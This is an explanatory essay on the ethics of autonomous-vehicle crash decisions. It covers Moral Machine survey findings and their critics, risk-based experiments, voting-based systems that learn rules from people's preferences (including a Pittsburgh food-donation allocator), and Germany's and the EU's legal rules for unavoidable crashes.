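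The reply's best evidence came from unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, players could explain their priorities on a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player who wanted the car to treat them equally could put it in the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers data from 585,531 users.

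The most common slider answers favoured humans, saving more lives, the young and people crossing legally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving. The researchers counted these results as confirmed too, because the Moral Machine had found only weak preferences on those attributes. The only clear disagreement between the scenarios and the sliders was over social status. Players had favoured people of higher status in the scenarios, but on the sliders they preferred to treat everyone equally. Awad and colleagues thought the scenarios had probably revealed an implicit bias, and that the players would be unhappy if a car acted on it. The results were similar when the researchers counted only users who had moved the slider in question.

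### What each method can show

The two sides were closer than they appeared in the exchange. On gender and fitness, the most common slider position was the one Bigman and Gray would have predicted, and both sides accepted that the results for status did not reflect what people want. Bigman and Gray's second study also found that a small majority favored sparing people who cross legally. The two sides still disagreed mainly about age.

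Neither the Moral Machine's scenarios nor direct questions about each feature settle the dispute. The scenarios can show how people weigh considerations against each other, such as whether they would sacrifice two elderly people for one child, which separate questions cannot show. But the scenarios cannot distinguish someone who objects to any use of age from someone who has no view about it. A direct question can identify the objection, but people may give the answer that sounds most respectable, and small changes in wording can change the results substantially.

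The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but they have other weaknesses. They started near the player's earlier forced choices, which may have influenced the final positions. No label marked the midpoint as equality. Only about a quarter of the players provided slider data, so these users had in effect volunteered twice, first to play and then to use the sliders.

Bigman later helped to test a more precise third option. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat equally" does not specify what a car should do. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, ignoring gender does not determine who dies. A car that never swerves would kill the woman, a car that chooses at random would give each of them the same chance of dying, and a fleet that alternates would kill men and women in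 turn.

Some cases need more than one rule. Suppose the car is about to hit a mother and her child, and could save one by swerving left or the other by swerving right. Staying on course would kill both, and a random choice among all three manoeuvres might too. The car therefore has to rule out staying on course first, then choose at random between left and right.

They put dilemmas about age, gender and status to 102 people and offered one of these three impartial rules as the third option. Overall, people chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. Never swerving was the most popular (76%), ahead of random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). In the status dilemmas, people chose an impartial rule 74% of the time. The table compares the age and gender results with the earlier ones.

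| Third option | Impartial answers, age | Impartial answers, gender |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 77% | 98% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 61% | 93% |
| Never swerve, choose at random or alternate | 41% | 90% |

The samples differed and the last was small, so the exact figures are not comparable. Still, support for ignoring gender hardly changed with the wording, whereas support for ignoring age fell as the options became more concrete. In the newest study, 59% of answers favoured saving the child. It seems that most people do not want cars to consider gender or status, and that opinion about age is divided or unsettled.

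Even the preference for saving more lives may depend on the available options. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), in *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, ran three experiments on crashes in which the car could save either one life or many. They found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival, which is equivalent to Taurek's coin flip. With one passenger and five pedestrians, an average of three people would die under this rule, compared with one if the car always saved the larger group. The Moral Machine did not offer a lottery, so it could not have detected this preference.

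### Certain deaths and probable ones

Every death in the Moral Machine was certain, and the car always knew whether it was facing a child or an adult. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The critics went further. Krügel (2024), in the dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reviews several of their arguments:

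- Nyholm and Smids held that people may judge risky choices in a categorically different way from certain ones, so answers about certain deaths may not carry over.
- Himmelreich argued that a crash is rarely both unavoidable and controllable, because a car that can still steer towards a chosen victim can usually avoid the crash.
- Davnall argued that emergency braking is always the best response, because of how cars behave physically, so there is nothing left to choose.
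- Engineers add that sensor readings contain noise and that it makes more sense to prevent collisions than to rank their victims.

Shariff responded to this kind of objection in Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018). A car driving between a truck and a bicycle lane has to choose its position, and moving slightly towards the bicycles makes it less likely to hit the truck but more likely to hit a cyclist. Suppose each such manoeuvre reduces the chance of killing a car occupant by one in 100 million and increases the chance of killing a cyclist by one in 50 million. Over a billion manoeuvres, about 10 fewer car occupants and 20 more cyclists would die. Shariff called this the "statistical trolley problem".

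It is a good reply to the claims that the dilemmas never arise and that emergency braking resolves them, but it does not show that people would make the same choices about small risks as about certain deaths. Other researchers have directly tested whether they would.

### Replacing certainty with risk

Krügel and Matthias Uhl gave 1,011 Americans trolley problems with varying odds. When the trolley was certain to kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one, 92% supported diverting it. Support was 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, and fell gradually to 49% as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%.

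With an 80% chance of escape, the expected number of deaths among the five is 5 × 0.2, or one, the same as on the other track. Minimising expected deaths then gives no reason to prefer either track, which may explain why participants split almost evenly. But applied strictly, that rule would require diverting the trolley at any lower chance of escape, and support for diverting was already falling before the chance reached 80%. Some participants apparently gave extra weight to the certainty that the single person would die.

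In another version, an empty AV had to pass close to either one road worker or a group of five. The risk of hitting the single worker was always 1%, while the risk of hitting the group varied from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as for the trolley. When both risks were 1%, 90% of respondents would endanger the single worker. So, at least for choices about numbers, adding risk changed people's judgements gradually, not categorically as Nyholm and Smids had suspected.

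Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, found a larger departure from minimising expected harm. In two experiments with 1,638 participants in total, an AV could stay in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit someone. Participants' opinions varied considerably with the odds when they knew them, but much less when they did not. They seemed to regard staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss, and they were more forgiving of this default if someone got hurt. That suggests stronger support for inaction than the Moral Machine found, perhaps because the Moral Machine's cars had no brakes, so staying on course could not count as trying to stop.

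The German survey mentioned earlier moved furthest from the trolley problem. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked the 1,807 participants to position an AV between two other road users, using a slider with 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and driving closer to one road user made a collision with that user more likely. The middle position had the lowest total risk.

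On average, people placed the AV closer to the car with fewer passengers, but the shift was modest, at about two steps for each additional unit in the ratio of passengers between the two cars. They probably accepted some risk to themselves knowingly, because 92% of about 100 participants in a follow-up correctly said that the middle was safest for an AV they were riding in. People gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but this difference was only marginally significant.

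Both the Moral Machine and the German survey therefore found that the number of people at risk matters to respondents, but the German participants moved only a little way from the fuller car. The Moral Machine could not measure such a compromise because its respondents had to choose one of two pictures. The German survey still left out injuries, since every collision was fatal, and it did not vary the age or gender of the people at risk. The evidence on personal features thus comes mainly from scenarios in which deaths are certain.

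### More realistic scenes

Another complaint is that the Moral Machine was too much like a game. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Goodness behind a wheel*, but the virtual-reality studies they review mostly support the main results. In one, participants driving a simulated car along a two-lane road had to choose which obstacles to avoid, and they tended to spare humans over animals, groups over individuals, and younger people over older ones. Later simulator studies found broadly the same pattern, though pavements and crossings sometimes changed whom people were willing to sacrifice. Another study compared written descriptions, desktop video and immersive virtual reality and found no significant difference in such choices. The cartoon-like pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the preference for the young, but these simulators also made people choose between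 victims, so the studies do not resolve Bigman and Gray's objection.

Cecchini and colleagues' own experiments used scenes of ordinary traffic with no lives at stake. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules, and whether a collision followed. Professional ethicists judged the scenes in the first experiment, and members of the public judged them in the second. The driver's character strongly and consistently affected how acceptable people found the driving. The effects of the rules and the outcome were less robust. It is uncertain how far this applies to AVs, because software has no character in the human sense, though people may attribute one to a car that accelerates hard or does not give way. The Moral Machine could not have measured a similar effect, because its players saw only a car with failed brakes and the people it might kill.

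## Systems that learn a rule from people's votes

The Moral Machine's averages summarise its players' preferences, but a car would need a decision for the particular crash it faces. Virtual democracy is one way to get from preferences to decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes it as learning a model of each person's preferences and combining the models' predictions whenever a new dilemma arises. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists applications of this approach to AVs, food donation and kidney exchange.

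### From answers to a decision

The usual method has four steps:

1. Each voter answers a series of pairwise comparisons.
2. A computer fits a separate set of weights to each voter's answers, in the way described earlier for a learned scoring rule.
3. When a new case arises, the computer uses each voter's weights to score the available options and rank them as that voter probably would.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings into one decision.

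Suppose a charity has one load of food to give to one of three pantries. Pantry A scores 9 out of 10 for need but 1 for closeness to the donor, B scores 6 for both, and C scores 1 for need and 9 for closeness. Three voters, who weigh need and closeness differently, rank the pantries. The charity combines their rankings with the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

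| Voter's weights | Pantry A | Pantry B | Pantry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need 0.8, closeness 0.2 | 7.4 (2 points) | 6.0 (1 point) | 2.6 (0 points) |
| Need 0.2, closeness 0.8 | 2.6 (0 points) | 6.0 (1 point) | 7.4 (2 points) |
| Need 0.6, closeness 0.4 | 5.8 (1 point) | 6.0 (2 points) | 4.2 (0 points) |
| **Borda total** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

B receives the food. Each pantry is one voter's favourite, so a vote on first choices alone would have tied. An option's Borda total equals the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to estimate an option's Borda score from the share of its comparisons that it wins, without full rankings.

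The predicted rankings will contain mistakes, so it matters how sensitive the voting rule is to them. Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is robust, meaning it will probably pick the same winner from the predicted rankings as from the true ones. They also proved that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities is not robust. Roughly speaking, errors in different comparisons tend to cancel out in a Borda total, but a single error can reverse a one-vote majority.

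The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. The last voter barely prefers B to A, yet B gains as much from that ranking as A gains over B from the first voter, who cares much more. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) calculates how much this can cost. In its model, voters usually but not always choose the option that is better for them, and a number β is higher the more consistently they do so. The best option's total benefit can be at most

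β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times that of the Borda winner. This is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 5.1 when β is 5. The guarantee gets worse as voters become more consistent, because inconsistency carries information. Someone with a mild preference for A will sometimes choose B, but if people never waver, their mild preferences look the same as strong ones.

### A rule from 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system of this kind for AVs in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using about 18 million pairwise comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine players. Each option had 23 features: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, the number of victims of each of 20 character types, and the total number of victims.

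Their voter model, known as the Thurstone-Mosteller model, gives each option a score that is a weighted sum of its features. The voter's actual feeling about the option varies randomly around this score, following a bell curve. The chance of choosing one option over another is then

P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 0.5 gives 69%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

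A car has too little time in an emergency to collect votes from 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance to make a single summary model. In the pantry example, the average weights are about 0.53 for need and 0.47 for closeness, which gives scores of 5.3 for A, 6.0 for B and 4.7 for C, the same order as in the Borda count.

The summary model still includes random variation, so it implies how often each possible ranking would occur, as if it were an electorate. The researchers then needed a property they called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In this invented electorate of 100 voters, A swap-dominates B:

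| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 15 | C, B, A | 5 |

In such an electorate, B cannot beat A under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ranking. Most familiar rules meet both conditions, including the Borda count and a vote on first choices. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in the summary model, an option with a higher score swap-dominates every option with a lower one. The car can therefore pick the option with the highest score without anyone having to settle which voting rule is best.

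This simplification also prevents a kind of inconsistency. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count chooses x, but if the losing options u and v become unavailable, it chooses y. A car using the summary model would not change its decision when losing options become unavailable.

The proof applies to the rankings that the summary model implies, not to the voters' own rankings. To see whether averaging distorted the vote, the researchers used 3,000 test cases to compare the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

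The two calculations compared here use the same models of individual players, so they can agree and both be wrong if those models misrepresent the players. Each player had answered only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, the models led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100. The researchers expected much of the error to cancel out across so many players.

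They also acknowledged that the Moral Machine's choice of features was contentious. They meant the vote to be used only when every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

### Dividing food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver the food. A dispatcher could have to assign more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more fairly, but sending it to needier places might mean longer drives.

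Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing an allocation system with the people involved. They chose eight features from those that participants in earlier interviews had mentioned most often:

- the travel time from the donor
- the number of people the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the neighbourhood it serves
- the neighbourhood's median income
- the neighbourhood's poverty rate
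- the time since the organisation's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
- whether the food was of a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

They left out the organisations' types and addresses, details that might have led participants to make assumptions about the race, gender or age of the people served.

Participants answered 40 to 50 comparisons each to train a model, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. Fifteen also wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each feature. After seeing how both models behaved, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their written rule. The learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of new answers, compared with 78% for the written rules.

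Nearly everyone thought that some groups should have more say than others. Their average suggestions became the voting weights:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member therefore had about five times as much influence as someone from a recipient organisation. Participants said the staff should have a large share because they knew the whole operation. Donors got little influence because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building, and most donors agreed with this.

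For each donation, the system combines the 23 rankings with a weighted Borda count and shows the top twelve organisations to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice. Almost all the participants liked having a person decide, because a person might know things that aren't in the data. One staff member gave the example of a recipient that loves peaches and makes pies with them.

The researchers ran the system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done. In the table, the Gini index measures inequality between organisations, from 0 if all receive the same number of donations to 100 if one receives everything.

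| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in those areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, probably because the dispatchers were not making the best possible trade-off between the two. *WeBuildAI* attributes the uneven distribution partly to memory, since busy dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently. A computer that considers all 380 organisations can find one that is both needier and closer.

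The comparison therefore shows that a consistent formula would probably have done better than hurried dispatchers, but it does not show that the voting caused the improvement. The charity's staff might have achieved similar results by choosing the weights themselves. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, though it did not favour poorer areas as the voting system did. The test was also a simulation on past data, so it could not show whether organisations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have agreed to deliver it.

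### Why preferences might carry authority

A common argument for using people's preferences is that there is no agreed alternative. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that when even ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, society's views are the best available approximation of them. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add that policymakers who rely on ethical theory alone can pick whichever theory or expert suits their existing opinions. Moral theories also depend partly on intuitions about cases, and in practice these are the intuitions of a few philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

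Another argument is about legitimacy. Savulescu and colleagues hold that in a democracy, public support for a policy is a reason in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, the people subject to a rule about who bears the risk of a crash should have had some part in making it, even if there is a good argument for it.

Participation may also make a system easier to accept. Lee and colleagues cite Boston, where officials tried to use software to set school start times that would reduce racial disparities. Residents objected that it ignored other things they valued, and the city never adopted it. In Pittsburgh, all the participants said that involving several groups had increased their trust in the system and the charity. But they had volunteered for the study, so they may already have liked the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff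 gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still considered the system fair.

### Shared prejudice does not average out

Averaging votes can remove random errors, but it preserves any bias that most voters share. The errors cancel if half the voters slightly overvalue speed and the other half slightly undervalue it, but if nearly all of them undervalue disabled people's lives, that bias remains in the average. Savulescu and colleagues report research in which people consistently chose to save non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. They also note that some views now regarded as prejudice, such as the inferiority of women, were once almost universal.

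The simplest safeguard is to remove the features that invite prejudice, as Lee and colleagues did with addresses, so that the model cannot give them any weight. But somebody has to decide which features to remove, and the vote cannot settle this because a majority may want to keep the features that invite prejudice. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the vote to what people could justify to one another on shared principles, but they admit that setting this limit fairly is an unsolved problem.

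The list of options can also limit what voters express. *Generative Social Choice* points out that virtual democracy predicts preferences over a fixed set of alternatives and does not create new alternatives. A car using Noothigattu and colleagues' system could therefore never choose by lottery, however many people wanted it to.

### Outvoted minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with identical preferences among its members. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures the groups' disagreement, from 0° if they agree on every case to 180° if they disagree on every case. The researchers then calculated how often the averaged weights produce the minority's preferred choice in cases where the groups disagree.

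Under their model, a minority making up 30% of the population gets its way less than 30% of the time, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly:

| Angle between the groups' preferences | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |

The more the groups disagree, the more their preference vectors cancel out when combined. The result points mostly in the majority's direction, so the minority has the least influence when its disagreement with the majority is greatest.

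The results are worse if people exaggerate. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can overstate its view in the opposite direction until the average matches what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group can gain by changing its report. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists unless the angle is more than about 155°.

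Lee and colleagues considered such manipulation unlikely in Pittsburgh because each person's model influences a long series of unpredictable decisions, making it hard to work out which false answers would help. That is plausible for a few dozen people dividing up food, but less reassuring for a national vote on how cars should behave, where organised groups could tell their supporters how to answer. Feffer and colleagues argue that people could manipulate the result without coordinating if they knew the sizes of the groups and which way the average was leaning.

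One alternative is to take the median of each weight instead of the mean. This removes the incentive to lie, but in the two-group example the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of prevailing. But if a country drew one person to set the rule for all its cars, the minority would win either everything or nothing. Drawing a new person for each crash would divide the decisions more evenly, but it would also make every car unpredictable.

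*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies voting rules that aim to give each group of voters its proportional share of a long series of decisions. It tests the rules on Moral Machine data, with countries as the voters, and warns against using such models in real applications without much more testing. The idea suits food donation well, since an organisation that misses out today can have priority tomorrow. It suits crashes less well, because a fair division of decisions between groups of voters does not compensate someone who dies when a decision goes to another group.

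### From preferences to judgements

John Harris rejects the whole project. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the Moral Machine's work "useless" and the idea that people's preferences might decide who lives and who dies "outrageous in the extreme". In his view, an outcome is not justified just because many people prefer it.

The participants in Pittsburgh noticed a similar gap in their own answers. When one staff member compared pairs of organisations, she thought about day-to-day operations and gave priority to travel time. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She eventually chose the learned model because she found it more practical. A participant from a recipient organisation kept his written rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should come from principles, not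 case-by-case reactions. The learned model is clearly better for predicting his choices, but he had good reason to reject it as a representation of what he believes is right.

Savulescu and colleagues propose to close this gap in stages. Researchers first screen the preferences, discarding answers that depend on wording or mood and checking that the sample represents the population. Citizens' juries can then discuss the results. Finally, policymakers and experts compare the surviving preferences with the main ethical theories. Each theory that agrees with a preference adds to its support, but policymakers should set aside any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular. In their book *Moral AI*, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer also propose correcting people's preferences for bias caused by ignorance before combining them, according to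 a blog post published by BMJ.

Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, applies the procedure to whether to save the greater number. In a survey of 109 people, only two would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. Utilitarianism supports saving the five, as does contractualism, which holds that the right policy is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Harris's egalitarianism favours the coin toss, because each person's wish to live counts equally. Savulescu concludes that saving the greater number is the more plausible policy, since two leading theories and public opinion support it.

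Age is a harder case. Both theories favour saving a 20-year-old over a 60-year-old, who probably has fewer years left. But the public also prefers to save a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old when each would live another 20 years, and utilitarianism gives no reason for that. Savulescu suggests that the younger person may deserve more because they have lived fewer years, and accepts that societies might reach different conclusions.

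The procedure is a reasonable answer to Harris, because it gives public opinion some weight but not the final say. But its results depend on choices it does not settle, such as which theories to include. With three theories, egalitarianism loses two to one, and a different list might produce a different result. Savulescu partly concedes this by saying that a full exercise would include more theories. The screening is also difficult to do well. Savulescu and colleagues considered the Moral Machine data fairly robust to framing, partly because written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas gave the same results. Bigman and Gray used a much tougher test by offering a third option, and most of the preferences about personal features disappeared. Even the support for saving the greater number may be less solid than the survey of 109 people suggests, because Matros and colleagues found support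 for equal chances.

### Who should have a vote

Another reply to the critics is to ask only the people whom the rule will affect. They know more about the consequences and have to live with them. Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that affected communities should direct the development of technology, so that it addresses the problems they actually have. The Pittsburgh system came closer to this than the Moral Machine, most of whose players will never encounter the cars they were judging.

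Even Lee and colleagues left out the people who eat the food. They explained that these clients usually knew nothing about how the donations arrived, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations, who held 24% of the vote, spoke for them instead, so the people with the most at stake had only indirect influence. The researchers planned to include clients in later work. All but one of the participants were white, and volunteers needed a car and free time.

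Proper participation is also slow. Those who completed the Pittsburgh study attended four or five individual sessions, and the result applies to one charity in one city. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, observe that most participatory systems are similarly tied to their context, and propose a more general framework for balancing the preferences of groups that disagree. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies voting theory to the collective control of AI in general. It cites research on how preferences change over time. Such changes are a problem for any rule learned from a single round of answers. Lee and colleagues considered letting people join at any time and update their models.

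Restricting the vote to the people affected is most practical when they are few and easy to identify, as they are for a food charity. How cars behave on public roads affects almost everyone, including children and foreign visitors, so the restriction would exclude hardly anyone, and a survey would still miss many of those affected. Savulescu and colleagues treat the output of their procedure as a proposed rule for cars, which elected legislators can amend or reject through the ordinary democratic process.

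## Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes and the laws that followed

Germany wrote rules for crash dilemmas into law in 2021, four years after a committee of experts drafted them. The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in July 2016, and it presented 20 guidelines in June 2017. Christoph Luetge, one of its members, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that few, if any, broad, independent committees had produced an ethics code for such vehicles before governments regulated them.

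### The commission's rules

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, representatives of motorists and consumers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their task was to answer the ethical and legal questions that automated vehicles raised. A working group under the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf dealt with unavoidable harm. The commission's guidelines had no legal force.

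The commission wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas wherever possible. For the crashes that remain, it recommended that:

- Human life should come before animals and property.
- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Software must not "offset" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
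- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The recommendation about numbers is hard to interpret. Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for five people and can veer left, where it would hit two of them, or right, where it would hit the other three. All five are already in danger, and the commission thought that software might be allowed to save as many as possible, though its experts disagreed. But the commission rejected swerving into someone on the pavement who was not already in danger, even if that was the only way to save all five.

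It is also unclear who counts as uninvolved. The car's passengers help create the risk and a person on a park bench does not, but a pedestrian on a crossing is harder to classify. The commission warned that genuine dilemmas depend on the specific situation, and that nobody could program a car to handle them in an "ethically unquestionable" way.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting comes from German constitutional law. The first sentence of the constitution is "Human dignity shall be inviolable." After the September 2001 attacks, parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers were about to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in February 2006, holding that the state would be treating the innocent people on board as mere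 objects by killing them to save others.

The court did not think it mattered that the passengers might have only minutes to live. It also rejected the idea that anyone who boards a plane consents to being shot down. It treated an aircraft carrying only the attackers differently, because they were responsible for the danger and could end it themselves.

German criminal lawyers had been discussing similar cases for decades. In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's essay, Hans Welzel described a case much like the trolley problem, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight wagon away from a crowded passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. The commission similarly said that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable.

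Courts judge a driver's decision afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account. A programmer who writes the rule months earlier is not under the pressure a driver faces in a crash, and the commission concluded that software could not simply copy what courts excuse in a driver. Even when the facts look the same, legislators deciding how thousands of cars should behave face a different question from Welzel's, which was whether to punish one official for one decision.

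### Does it matter that the victims are unknown?

The commission nevertheless saw a difference between an aircraft and a car. When a programmer writes a car's software, nobody knows whom it will injure or kill. If the programming reduced the risk to every road user equally, it would also have been in the interest of the eventual victims, before anyone could identify them. Minimising the number of victims might then be compatible with human dignity. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It reasoned that the individual is "sacrosanct", so the law may not oblige anyone to sacrifice themselves for others.

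An obvious problem with the argument is that the aviation law was also a general rule made in advance. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on the plane or on the ground, and many people could have been in either place. The court still judged the law by what it would do to the passengers, so not knowing who the victims will be can't be the whole difference between the two cases.

A better distinction is that shooting down an aircraft is certain to kill everyone on board, whereas swerving usually changes the odds. The European Court of Human Rights relied on a similar point in a 2011 case about the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces pumped in a gas that incapacitated the hostage-takers but also killed many hostages. The court accepted the use of the gas partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it, although it found that Russia had violated the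 right to life by planning the rescue badly. The case differs from a car crash in that the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, while a car that swerves endangers one person to benefit others.

The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is also hard to meet. In the following illustration, a car is equally likely to be about to hit one person or a group of five, and it can always swerve from one to the other.

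| Rule | Risk to the person alone | Risk to each member of the group | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Someone equally likely to be any of the six people would prefer the second rule, which cuts their risk from 50% to about 17%. A person who nearly always walks alone would not, because it doubles their risk in such a crash. That person is in the same position as Taurek's southern islanders.

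A defender of the commission's argument could answer that the person walking alone is still safer than with human drivers. Suppose AVs cut that person's annual risk from 100 units to 10, and the rule about numbers then raises it to 10.1. The benefit comes from the cars, and the person would be slightly safer if the cars did not follow the rule. The argument gives a good reason to count numbers where people are exposed to roughly the same risks, and a weaker one where it is predictable who will be in the smaller group.

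### What the 2021 act requires

The Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021. It allows vehicles to drive without a driver in approved areas, provided they have an accident-avoidance system that:

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, and gives human life the highest priority;
- does not weigh people by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

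A decree of June 2022 added a requirement known as the "Mercedes rule", after the remark that the company disowned. If a car can avoid endangering its occupants only by endangering other road users or uninvolved people, it must not give its occupants priority over those people. The rule does not require the car to sacrifice its passengers. If one passenger and one pedestrian face the same risk, the rule allows the car to protect either, as long as the software does not favour the passenger for being inside.

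Parliament took over the commission's ban on weighing personal features but not its ban on offsetting victims. Neither the act nor the decree has a rule on whether a car should swerve to save five people if that would kill one. "Reduce harm" could mean reducing the number of deaths, which would favor swerving, but most German legal scholars read the constitution as strictly prohibiting the offsetting of lives. Iris Eisenberger reads Austrian law the same way, though others in Austria disagree. Hilgendorf suspects that once such decisions are no longer just textbook hypotheticals, people will be unable to maintain that one life weighs as much as any number of others.

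Until a court or parliament settles the matter, manufacturers have to choose an interpretation, because a car must still do something when the choice is between hitting five people and hitting one. This is an odd result for a law intended to keep such decisions out of private hands, but an understandable one, since the experts could not agree either.

The act also has no figures for comparing risks. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 1% chance of killing a cyclist and another has a 90% chance of breaking a pedestrian's leg. If human life always comes first, the car should choose the second. It should do so even if the cyclist's risk of death were one in a million, which few people would accept. The programmer therefore has to decide how small a risk of death must be before it stops taking priority, and engineers have proposed formulas for this.

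### The same rules across Europe

The European Union adopted similar rules a year later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements an automated driving system must meet before national authorities can approve it for fully automated vehicles. In an emergency, the system must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to occupants and other road users. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics or prioritise occupants over people outside the vehicle. The regulation is binding in every member state.

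| Question | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German act and decree | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life or property? | Human life first | Human life first | Human life first |
| May age or gender count? | No | No | No |
| May passengers come first? | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | No | No |
| May numbers count? | No offsetting, but reducing injuries in general may be justifiable | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

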